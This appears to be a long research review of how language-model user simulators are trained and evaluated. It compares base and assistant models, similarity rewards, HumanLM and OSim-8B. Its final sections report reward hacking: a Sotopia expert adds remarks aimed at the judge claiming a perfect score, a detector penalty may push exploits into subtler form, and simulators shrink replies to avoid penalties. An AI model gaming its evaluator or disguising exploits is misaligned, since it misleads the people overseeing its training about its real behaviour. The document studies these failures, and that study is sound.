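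The choice of simulator also affected the assistant's measured performance. Naous and colleagues had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per task. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but UserLM-8b conveyed 76.7% of the information in the task, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and was far more likely to add requirements that were not in the task. Some of the drop may come from these incomplete or altered tasks. Nobody gave the same tasks to real users, so it is unclear which score is closer to the truth, though agents in the customer-service study with 451 participants did do worse with people than with prompted simulators.

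### The same models before and after assistant training

GPT-4o and UserLM-8b differ in size, data and much else. Kang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing base models against instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They used conversations from five collections:

- **Reddit:** discussions between people.
- **WildChat and LMSYS-Chat:** people's chats with language models.
- **MultiWOZ:** conversations in which one person helps another to find and book places such as restaurants.
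- **DialOp:** conversations in which one person helps another to plan a trip.

For each conversation, every model wrote eight versions of the next message. The base models continued the transcript, while the instruction-tuned models were told to continue as the user.

One test compares the model's loss on human text, $H(h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, p_\theta)$, with the entropy of its own replies, $H(p_\theta)$. If the simulator matches people, both equal $H(h)$. A model with low entropy and a high loss on human text puts most of its probability on replies that people rarely write. Equal values don't prove a match, because the model's replies could be varied and still differ from what people write. The table gives both quantities for Reddit as perplexities, which are their exponentials.

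| Model | Perplexity of people's replies | Perplexity of its own replies | MAUVE | Effective number of different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.966 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 24B, instruction-tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.900 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.967 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.773 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.955 | 6.3 |
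| Qwen3 14B, trained as a reasoning assistant | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.777 | 3.3 |

The last column estimates how many of the eight replies differ in meaning. Kang and colleagues had only one human reply per conversation, so there is no human figure to compare it with.

The paper describes the base models' perplexities on their own replies and on people's as nearly equal, but on Reddit the models' own replies were clearly less predictable. This suggests that base models make the opposite error and write more erratically than people do. Assistant training didn't always produce overconfidence either. On WildChat, the instruction-tuned Mistral had a perplexity of 7.0 on its own replies and 4.1 on people's.

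MAUVE compares whole collections of replies. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and an algorithm groups similar replies. Let $P$ be the share of human replies in each group and $Q$ the share of the model's replies. MAUVE mixes the two in every proportion:

$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)$ is large when the model misses kinds of reply that people give, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)$ is large when it gives kinds that people rarely do. Each value of $\lambda$ provides one point on a curve, with coordinates

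$$\Big(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

where $c$ is a fixed scaling constant. The score is the area under the curve, which is 1 when the two sets of shares are identical. A model can't get a high score by repeating one very human reply, because it would miss all the others. But MAUVE ignores which conversation a reply belongs to, so shuffling the replies between conversations wouldn't change the score.

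Kang and colleagues' full tables cover six pairs of models, each a base model and its assistant-trained version, on five collections. The base model had lower perplexity on people's replies in all 30 comparisons and a higher MAUVE score in 28. Both exceptions were Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ, where the 14-billion-parameter version's MAUVE score rose from 0.713 before assistant training to 0.750 after it.

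An example from DialOp shows what the scores reflect. One traveller had private notes about being careful about Covid and preferring outdoor seating. When the other person opened by asking how they were, the traveller wrote "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model gave a similar answer, but the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for Covid-friendly recommendations with outdoor seating. Instruction-tuned models stated an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. A language model counted the preferences, and it probably detected those of the instruction-tuned models more easily because those models copied the wording of the notes.

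Naous and colleagues found the opposite pattern in perplexity before any training on user messages. On WildChat, given a summary of the user's aim, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48.13 as a base model and 21.40 as an assistant. Kang and colleagues report a perplexity of only 4.33 on WildChat for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the difference may be because they left out opening messages, where a base model has no earlier conversation from which to infer the speaker. The two teams may also have formatted the conversations differently.

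### Human choices in psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on human behaviour beyond conversation. They used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. The experiments range from gambling tasks to deciding whether a word exists. They measured the probability each model gave to each participant's actual response.

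Binz and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting people after every kind of assistant training they examined. The average drop, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to handle images. These effects were small but consistent across three families of models, and they have grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the drop rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

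Overconfidence could explain assistants' worse likelihoods, but not the drop in accuracy that Binz and colleagues also found. Suppose 60% of participants choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 99% has a much worse likelihood than one that gives it 60%, but both have A as their most probable answer and would predict 60% of participants correctly. Since accuracy fell, the training must also have changed which answer the models considered most likely.

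They also tested whether describing the participant helps, as developers often assume when they write a persona into a prompt. Adding details such as age, nationality and education changed the results by between −0.02 and 0.02, which is practically nothing, for both base and instruction-tuned models. Such descriptions may still help a simulator match a group as a whole. But as Kang and colleagues point out, a few traits leave almost everything about an individual unspecified, so two runs with the same description can produce people who contradict each other.

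Instruction-tuned models predicted people less well when Binz and colleagues put the transcripts into the chat format used for talking to assistants, and Qwen3's predictions worsened the most. Kang and colleagues prompted their instruction-tuned models in a chat format, so the format may account for part of Qwen3's perplexity of 86.0. It doesn't affect the main results on Psych-201, because Binz and colleagues obtained those without it.

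Neither study isolates the effect of preference training. Turning a base model into an assistant usually also involves supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reasoning models are rewarded for correct answers too. All of these steps train the model to give good answers, and the comparisons don't show how much each contributes. Further training can help when the data come from people. Centaur, which was trained on human decisions, predicted people better than its starting model on tasks it had not seen, with an average $d$ of 0.28. UserLM-8b improved on its base model because its extra training used messages from real users.

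### A base model proposes, an assistant chooses

Base models also have weaknesses as simulators. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that these models sometimes produce replies that don't belong in the conversation and can lose track of a speaker's intentions and state of mind over long contexts. The experiments can't show how serious the second problem is, because each model wrote only one message after a real conversation.

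One proposed remedy is a tandem model. The base model writes $N$ candidate replies, and an instruction-tuned model picks one without editing it. In one version, the instruction-tuned model writes a plan covering the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, and then scores the candidates. In the other, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and takes the first that meets them all.

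Choosing the best of $N$ is itself a form of preference optimisation, with the instruction-tuned model as the judge. The simulator's parameters don't change, but the distribution of its replies does. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a random candidate scores lower than $y$. Any of the $N$ candidates could be $y$, and it wins if the other $N-1$ score lower, so without ties

$$p_N(y) = N\, F(y)^{N-1}\, p_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$$

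The divergence from the base model is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{base}}) = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_N}\big[\log F(y)\big] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step holds because the winner's $F$ behaves like the largest of $N$ random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages $-1/N$. Ties can only lower the result. With eight candidates, it is therefore at most about 1.20 nats per reply, or 12 nats over a ten-turn conversation.

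The limit means that no reply can become more than $N$ times as common as before, but a reply can still become much rarer. In the earlier example, 50% of customers were terse, 30% asked a follow-up question and 20% were rude. If the selector ranks follow-up questions highest and rude replies lowest, a simulator with eight candidates asks a follow-up question 94% of the time. It is rude only when all eight candidates are, about once in 390,000 replies. The divergence from the base model is still only 0.95 nats, because this direction of the KL divergence hardly penalises missing behaviour.

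Taking the first acceptable candidate changes the model's distribution less. If 80% of candidates meet the criteria, the divergence is about 0.22 nats as long as at least one candidate passes, and the acceptable replies keep their relative frequencies. The model can still play rude customers if the criteria require replies to fit the conversation, but not if they require politeness.

Selection helped in some cases and hurt in others. On MultiWOZ, when Qwen3 14B chose among replies from the Mistral base model, the MAUVE score rose from 0.674 to 0.866. When it chose among replies from its own base version, the score fell from 0.712 to 0.403. The Mistral tandem also ordered conversational moves more as people do, such as giving information after a request, but its replies were less varied in every collection. On MultiWOZ, the effective number of different replies fell from 5.1 to 3.9, about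 the same as for the instruction-tuned Mistral. Kang and colleagues' claim that tandem models achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity is therefore too strong.

### Where assistants beat specialised simulators

The case against assistants looks weaker on tests of social reasoning and role-play. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading assistants, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, with four earlier specialised simulators, including UserLM-8b. The best assistant beat the best specialised simulator on 22 of 23 benchmarks and tied with it on the other. The table shows some of these results alongside those of OSim-8B, the team's own simulator, which was trained on data from the same or closely related benchmarks.

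| Benchmark | Ability tested | Best assistant | Best earlier simulator | OSim-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Working out what others know or believe | 93.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| HiToM | Working out what others know or believe | 93.0 | 56.0 | 79.0 |
| ParaToMi | Working out what others know or believe | 99.0 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| LifeChoices | Making a character's decisions | 92.0 | 67.0 | 82.0 |
| CoSER | Playing literary characters | 66.5 | 30.3 | 62.6 |
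| UserLLM | Conversation | 72.1 | 44.6 | 90.1 |
| Sotopia-Hard | Social skills | 32.4 | 31.7 | 49.2 |

The earlier simulators have only seven or eight billion parameters, so size may account for much of the assistants' lead. Size can't explain the gap between the two versions of Qwen3 8B, which averaged 48.3 as an assistant and 26.9 as a base model. But the base model with half as many parameters averaged 47.8, and it is unlikely to be so much better at imitating people than the 8B base model. The 8B base model probably scored low because it often failed to answer in the form the tests required.

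These benchmarks do measure something that likelihood can miss. Suppose a customer leaves a chat before the agent confirms a refund. If the simulated customer comes back and writes "thx for the refund", the wording is natural, but the customer couldn't have known about the refund. Likelihood averages over every word, and most words reflect style and topic, so a simulator can have a low perplexity and still make this mistake regularly. A question about what the customer knows tests for the mistake directly. A test of a character's decisions shows whether a simulator can work out what follows from a long description of one person.

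However, many of these tests have one correct answer, so a simulator that always gave it would get full marks. People sometimes misjudge what others know, and a simulator of people should do so about as often. The benchmarks without an answer key mostly use a language model as the judge, which introduces that model's biases. A high score therefore shows that a model can work out what a person would know or do, but not that its answers vary as much as people's do.

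Zhou and colleagues also had simulators play the customer in the 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with people who had played the same role. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 93 on FANToM, scored only 45.3 out of 100 for reacting to the agent as people do, while people compared with each other scored 93.5. But some assistants did well. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 on reactions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score of any simulator, 76.1. Qwen3 8B, used as an ordinary assistant, scored 71.4 overall, compared with 62.0 for UserLM-8b. UserLM-8b learned from people chatting with ChatGPT about their own concerns, which may be poor preparation for playing a customer with a detailed brief.

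## Does rewarding similarity to the real reply make simulated speech more human?

GPT-4o was trained with judges who were looking for good answers, so it unsurprisingly plays customers badly. A similarity reward suits simulation better because the judge scores how well a reply matches what the real person said. Two studies from early 2026 tried this on conversation and reached opposite conclusions. Gandhi and colleagues found that the reward ruined their simulator and that imitation worked much better. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, found that the reward beat imitation.

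### Four ways to train one small model

Gandhi and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 written conversations between two people on subjects such as work, school and leisure. The simulator is given the conversation so far and writes the next turn. They split the training conversations at every turn, which gave 76,052 examples. The simulator was Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant model with only 3 billion parameters.

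They trained the model in four ways, using either a judge's score or the log probability of the real reply as the training signal, and having the model either reply directly or write out some reasoning first (a chain of thought).

In the judge conditions, the model wrote 16 candidate replies to each conversation. A language model gave each candidate two scores from 0 to 1, one for semantic similarity (whether it had the same meaning and intent as the real reply) and one for information completeness (whether it contained all the relevant information in the real reply). The reward was the sum of the two scores, and reinforcement learning favoured candidates whose reward was above the average for the 16.

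Gandhi and colleagues also considered scoring style and intentionality. They compared judges' scores with human ratings of 50 samples, and even Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.35 for style and 0.34 for intentionality. They therefore left out both criteria, so the final reward had no criterion for how people write.

Without reasoning, training on the log probability of the real reply is ordinary SFT. With reasoning, it takes some more mathematics.

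### Reasoning as a latent variable

DailyDialog records what people said but not what they were thinking, so there is no recorded reasoning to imitate. Gandhi and colleagues treat the reasoning $z$ as a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't show. The model first draws $z$ and then the reply, so the probability of the real reply $y$ is an average over everything the model might have written first:

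$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Nobody can sum over every possible piece of reasoning, and Gandhi and colleagues call direct optimisation of this quantity unstable. They maximise a lower bound instead. The logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality):

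$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\geq\; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

The bound can be far below the log probability of the real reply. Suppose the model's reasoning about the kettle customer is equally likely to conclude that they will mention the colour or that they will guess the date. If the real reply has a probability of 0.98 after the first conclusion and 0.02 after the second, its overall probability is 0.5, which has a log of −0.69. The bound is the average of the two separate logs, −0.02 and −3.91, which is −1.97.

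*Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, an earlier paper that derives the same bound for training models to reason, identifies the gap as a KL divergence. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the reasoning the model writes beforehand with the reasoning it would have been likely to write, given that the reply turned out to be $y$:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(z \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x, y)\big)$$

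By Bayes' rule, the gap closes only if the real reply is equally probable after every piece of reasoning the model might write. The bound therefore discourages reasoning that commits to one reply when the person could easily have given another.

To train on the bound, the developer needs its gradient, the direction in which to adjust $\theta$. Both factors inside the sum depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

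$$\nabla L = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) + \sum_z \nabla p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, both sums are averages over reasoning that the model can sample:

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\big(\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - b\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

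The first term is SFT on the real reply, with the model's own reasoning added to the context. The second is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, with the log probability of the real reply as the reward. The baseline $b$ is the average reward of the 16 samples for the same conversation. If three pieces of reasoning give the real reply log probabilities of −1, −2 and −3, the model becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the third. Subtracting $b$ makes the gradient estimate less noisy. A fixed $b$ doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all possible reasoning always sum to one.

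Rewarding similarity to the real reply requires no judge. The model also needs no KL penalty to keep it near its starting point, because the real replies already constrain it. Gandhi and colleagues found that larger penalties made training collapse, and set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to zero. For the judge-trained models they used a small coefficient, given as 0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix.

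### Higher scores and worse replies

To test the models, Gandhi and colleagues measured the log probability each model assigned to real replies that were not in its training data. They also asked two people to compare each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations.

| Training | Mean log probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −3.56 | 36.5% |
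| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Latent reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If the log probabilities are averages per token, as seems likely, SFT cut perplexity from about 35 to 5.6, and latent reasoning cut it to 3.5. Judge training without reasoning raised it to about 80, but the judge's scores kept improving, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it.

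The judge-trained models wrote long, over-accommodating replies. They reaffirmed details that the other speaker had just given, asked needless clarifying questions, repeated recent turns word for word and put alternative replies in parentheses. One reply was an implausible monologue full of tangential worries. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these habits, but new ones appeared.

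The completeness criterion helps explain this. Suppose half of kettle customers mention the missing order number, 40% mention the colour and 30% mention when they bought it. A reply that contains all three facts is complete whichever the real customer mentioned. Hardly anyone would write that reply, so a likelihood objective barely rewards a simulator for producing it, but a judge checking for completeness gives it full marks every time.

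Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever the objective rewards. When a judge scores the replies, reasoning lets the model work out what might earn points before it replies. That explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately. The human comparison also can't show that reasoning made the replies worse, because both models lost every time.

The fall from −4.4 to −10.2 may also exaggerate the damage. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that a log probability measured after one sampled piece of reasoning underestimates the true value, for the same reason that the bound does. If the sampled reasoning plans a monologue, the model gives a short real reply a very low probability, even if other reasoning would have led to it. Averaging the probabilities over many samples reduces this error,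 but Gandhi and colleagues don't report doing so. If they didn't, the figure for latent reasoning is also too low, and its lead over SFT in likelihood is larger than measured.

### How far the result reaches

People's preference for latent reasoning over SFT is too small to count as evidence. The win rates only make sense if ties counted as half a win, in which case the 2.5-percentage-point gap comes to five judgements out of 200. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points if the judgements are independent, and could be larger because the two annotators rated the same conversations. SFT's 10.75-point lead over the starting model is about twice the standard error at best, so only the failure of the judge-trained models is beyond doubt.

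Two examples in the paper favour latent reasoning. In one, a child felt ill and the real mother decided to take them to the doctor. The latent-reasoning model offered to call the doctor and stay at home, whereas the SFT model suggested that the child go to the doctor, apparently alone. In the other, someone's cat had run away, and the SFT model asked a question the conversation had already answered. Gandhi and colleagues chose both examples, which therefore illustrate a possible advantage but don't show how common it is.

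Results from Kwiatkowski and colleagues also give reason for caution about the likelihood gain. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with the same two-term gradient, but on other kinds of text. On maths problems with short answers, reasoning helped, and perplexity was 1.55 compared with 1.99 for SFT. On Alpaca, a set of instructions with mostly long answers, the reasoning shrank from 84 tokens to 17, including formatting, and the log probability was almost the same as for SFT (−0.8903 versus −0.8905). On mathematical proofs, the reasoning almost disappeared. Everyday replies are short, like the maths answers, but have no single correct answer, so neither the short-answer nor the long-answer results are a close guide to dialogue. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how long their model's reasoning was after training.

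According to the abstract, annotators chose the most human-like reply, but their instructions were to pick the one that was more natural and appropriate in context. A curt or distracted reply can be human and still be judged less appropriate. This does little to improve the case for the rambling judge-trained models, but it means that 49.75% isn't quite evidence that people couldn't tell the simulator from a person.

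The judge was another copy of the 3-billion-parameter model being trained. Gandhi and colleagues chose it because its scores on the two criteria correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, whose scores correlated above 0.5 with people's. This only weakly supports the choice, because if both correlations were exactly 0.5, the correlation between the small judge's scores and people's could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. All the tricks worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training.

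The judge-trained models also started from an assistant that had never been fine-tuned on human replies, whereas developers normally use preference training after imitation training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a similarity reward affects a simulator that has already learned to imitate people.

### HumanLM: scoring the state behind the reply

Wu and colleagues object to imitation because it can copy the style of a person's writing without the substance. In one of their examples, an SFT model learns that a user likes emojis and writes a reply that includes emojis but none of the user's arguments.

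The HumanLM paper also argues that a score for a whole reply doesn't show the model what to change, because a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion can get the same score as one with the right emotion and the wrong stance. HumanLM therefore also learns to describe the user's state of mind along six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style. The descriptions have to be specific. An emotion needs a target, for example, so "mild irritation" isn't enough.

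Training starts from Qwen3-8B, an assistant with 8 billion parameters. The model sometimes writes reasoning followed by a full reply, and sometimes only describes the user's state on one randomly chosen dimension. GPT-5 mini then compares four attempts at the same task with the user's real reply and gives each a score from 0 to 1, which is used as the reward. After training, the simulator writes only reasoning and a reply, but the reasoning tends to include the kinds of state it learned to describe.

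The judge has to infer the user's state from the reply, since nobody asked the YouTube commenters and Amazon reviewers in the data how they felt. To score a full reply, it lists between one and three key points in the real one, rates from 0 to 1 how well the simulated reply reflects each, and subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; C - P)$$

$C$ is the average rating, and $P$, also between 0 and 1, is a penalty for content that the real reply doesn't support. In the kettle example, the gushing reply gets $C = 1$ because it covers both of the real customer's points, but it also invents a date, a name and a capacity. The vague reply gets $C = 0.5$ because it covers one point, and it includes an unsupported "2 weeks ago". If the judge sets $P$ at 0.6 for the gushing reply and 0.1 for the vague one, both score 0.4.

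Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on Humanual, a benchmark they built from 216,000 replies by 26,000 users. It contains comments on news videos, book reviews, Reddit opinions on personal disputes, comments on political blogs, chats with assistants from WildChat, and emails from the energy company Enron. Except in the chats, the simulator also gets a profile of the user, drawn from up to 20 of their earlier replies. The table gives scores out of 100, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

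| Simulator | Match with the real reply, average of all six collections | Match with the user's state, chats only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| SFT | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| SFT with reasoning | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Similarity reward for replies only | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Similarity reward for replies only, with reasoning | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 | 10.8 |

HumanLM scored highest for matching real replies in all six collections. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 16.3%, ranging from 36.0% on book reviews to 4.3% (6.08 versus 5.83) on chats, the collection closest to a simulated user talking to an assistant. The simpler similarity reward was better than HumanLM at matching the state of chat users, and SFT was better than the untrained model.

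All the scores are low. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that users might not write the same reply twice, but they don't report what a second reply by the same person would score, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 13.2 is poor or close to the best achievable.

### The study with participants

Wu and colleagues also recruited people to answer a Reddit post about a personal dispute and compare their own reply with three simulated ones. The simulators had a profile based on each participant's answers to questions about their values and communication style. Participants rated HumanLM's reply most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The untrained Qwen3-8B with reasoning was rated most similar 30.6% of the time, and the model trained with a similarity reward for replies only, 27.9%.

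The number of participants is unclear. The conference abstract of *HumanLM* gives 37, while the preprint gives 111, exactly three times as many. Each person may have done the task three times, since the preprint's instructions mention returning participants. If so, the reported p-values for HumanLM's lead in similarity (0.028 and 0.003) are probably too low, because the test treats all 111 sets of ratings as coming from different people.

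The study provides less evidence about whether the replies seem human. Participants rated 76.6% of HumanLM's replies as at least "quite natural", compared with 72.1% for the untrained model. The difference is five replies out of 111, and the preprint reports no significance test for it. Participants also knew that all three replies came from AI systems. Wu and colleagues did not include an SFT model in the study, so their claim that HumanLM beats imitation is supported only by language model judges.

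Before comparing the replies, participants had to describe their own reply's stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style, the same six dimensions HumanLM had been trained on. This may have led them to look for the similarities HumanLM was best at producing and to pay less attention to wording or length.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Gandhi and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
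|---|---|---|
| Person simulated | Anyone in the conversation | Usually one user with a profile |
| Judge in training | Qwen-2.5-3B, the model being trained | GPT-5 mini |
| What the judge scores | The reply | The reply and the user's state |
| Extra content | Neither criterion penalises it | Penalised |
| Main automated test | Log probability of real replies | Match with the real reply |
| Question for people | Which reply is more natural and appropriate? | Which reply is most like yours? |

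In each study, the automated test resembles the training method that won. SFT and latent reasoning raise the log probability of real replies, so they should do well on a test that measures it. HumanLM was trained using a judge with the same scoring instructions as the judge in the test. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-5 mini guards against tricks that work on only one judge, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked the simulators in the same order on the political comments. But changing the judge doesn't change the criteria for a good reply in the instructions. Wu and colleagues don't report the probability HumanLM assigns to real replies, which may have fallen as it did in the study by Gandhi and colleagues.

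A score for matching one real reply also favours a simulator that always gives the typical answer, much as the Waymo score does with drivers at an amber light. If most users with a given profile would support the author of a Reddit post, a simulator that always does so will match the real user more often than one that supports the author only as often as those users do. Wu and colleagues report that SFT replies captured users' tone well but often took the opposite side from the real user. Some of these mismatches may be errors, and some may be variation that a faithful simulator should have, but the score can't be used to separate the two. Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work.

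Measures that neither method trains on would be more informative. Alongside perplexity, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) measures the difference between statistics of simulated and human text, as a proportion of the human value. If people averaged 10 words per message and a simulator averaged 15, the error on that statistic would be 0.5. This would have exposed the monologues, though comparing averages does not measure whether the spread around them is similar.

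The similarity reward itself probably did not ruin the replies in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues applied a similarity reward to a simulator already trained with SFT, using a much larger judge model and penalties for unsupported content and unusual length. Its win rate with human judges was 0.50 on chats and 0.52 on Reddit, compared with 0.49 and 0.41 for SFT alone. So the reward did no visible harm on chats and helped on Reddit, where the SFT simulator had more room to improve.

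## How do simulators learn to exploit an automated judge?

Penalties for unsupported content and unusual length block only the tricks that a developer has thought of. When Gandhi and colleagues suppressed some of the rambling habits that their small judge scored highly, new ones appeared. Realism is especially easy to fake because, unlike a sum, it has no single correct answer that a program can check. Customers could truthfully describe a broken kettle in many ways, and the judge has only the text to evaluate.

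A simulator's text can sound human even when its behaviour makes no sense. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MirrorBench, a benchmark for simulated users. A real user asked how lightning works, then asked for the explanation again in terms an eight-year-old would understand. GPT-5.4, playing this user, opened the conversation by asking for an "even simpler" version, before the assistant had explained anything. The judge, also GPT-5.4, accepted the simulated conversation as human when it read it alone, but picked the real one in a blind comparison of the two.

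### Which weakness a simulator exploits first

Training can reinforce only replies that the simulator actually writes, so some of a judge's weaknesses may never matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict which weakness a model will exploit. They studied language models that judge maths answers, some of which accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. For each such pattern they calculated its exposure:

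$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses in a training step, $p$ is the share of responses that follow the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. If a step has 256 responses, 2% of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts 60% of those, then about three responses per step are wrongly rewarded.

The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Lyu and colleagues had added the patterns to the model's earlier training data because the model hardly ever wrote them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses). This step is probably unnecessary for simulators, because an assistant playing a customer already writes long, polite replies most of the time. If the judge overrates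 those replies, their exposure is high from the first step.

The exploits took hold only on hard problems. This follows from the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight earns a point and the rest earn nothing, its adjusted reward is 2.47. If six earn a point, each gets only 0.54. A trick therefore has the most influence when honest attempts fail. Matching a real person's reply may often be hard in this sense, since even HumanLM averaged only 13.2 out of 100.

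### How Zhou and colleagues built OSim-8B

Zhou and colleagues ran into several exploits while building OSim-8B, the simulator that beat leading assistants on some conversation benchmarks. They first trained the base version of Qwen3 8B further on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, a step they call midtraining. The model learned by imitation in this step, for example by learning to write the user's side of chats with assistants. Many datasets didn't describe the speakers, so a language model wrote descriptions from the first 60% of each conversation. Leaving out the rest reduces the risk that a description will reveal how the conversation ends, which was the problem with the labels Tennenholtz and colleagues examined. Midtraining cut perplexity on human messages from 12.54 to 4.95.

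Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each of their 23 benchmark tasks. They started each expert from the assistant version of Qwen3 8B, not the midtrained model, and used no KL penalty. To combine the experts, they had each one write eight replies to every prompt and kept the reply with the highest reward. They then fine-tuned the midtrained model on 58,702 of these replies, which is called distillation. The final model therefore also learns by imitation, but from the experts' highest-scoring replies instead of people's. If an expert has learned a trick that the judge rewards, distillation can pass it on to the final model.

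The average benchmark score rose from 26.9 for the base model to 41.1 after midtraining and 64.6 for the final model. The tasks with a language model judge used the same judge for training and testing, usually GPT-5 nano, so part of the final gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. When Zhou and colleagues skipped midtraining on human interactions, the final average was still 63.8, so the benchmarks barely distinguish models that had this training from models that did not. On HumT, a measure of how human a text sounds that was not used in training, the assistant version scored 4.2, the midtrained model 13.4 and the final model 11.9.

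### Remarks aimed at the judge

One of the 23 tasks comes from Sotopia, in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. In one scene, a seller needs at least $17.30 and the buyer keeps offering less. A language model scores the conversation on seven dimensions, including believability, the characters' relationship and whether they kept their secrets.

During training, the Sotopia expert began adding remarks to the dialogue that were meant for the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. No real seller would say that to a buyer, but the judge scores only the transcript, which now includes a claim about what the score should be.

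Zhou and colleagues added a language model that looks for such remarks and a penalty for each one it finds. The detected rate fell from 20–25% to nearly zero. This drop may overstate the improvement, because the penalty also rewards subtler remarks that the detector misses. For example, a character might raise the relationship score by saying "we've never got on better" without alerting the detector. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) warns of the same problem in training models to write code, where intervening during training encourages models to disguise their exploits. A better test would be to have people read a sample of the conversations after training.

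### Saying less to make fewer mistakes

Zhou and colleagues' training produced a different failure on Wu and colleagues' Humanual benchmark. The judge subtracted points for mistakes, so the simulator could avoid most penalties by saying almost nothing. Its replies shrank to phrases such as "I'm okay" and "I'm fine".

The same kind of reward also distorted the length of replies in CoSER, where the simulator plays characters from novels. Sun and colleagues give a scoring formula for CoSER that shows how this can happen. A judge lists the flaws in a conversation and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. With $S$ as the total severity and $n$ as the number of turns, the score is

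$$100 - 5\,(S - 0.3\,n)$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. A conversation of 14 turns, about the average, has an allowance of 4.2 severity points. If its flaws add up to 14, it scores 51. If the simulator cuts each turn to a few bland words and the total falls to 4, it scores 100. The allowance depends on the number of turns and not on their length, so shorter turns cost nothing.

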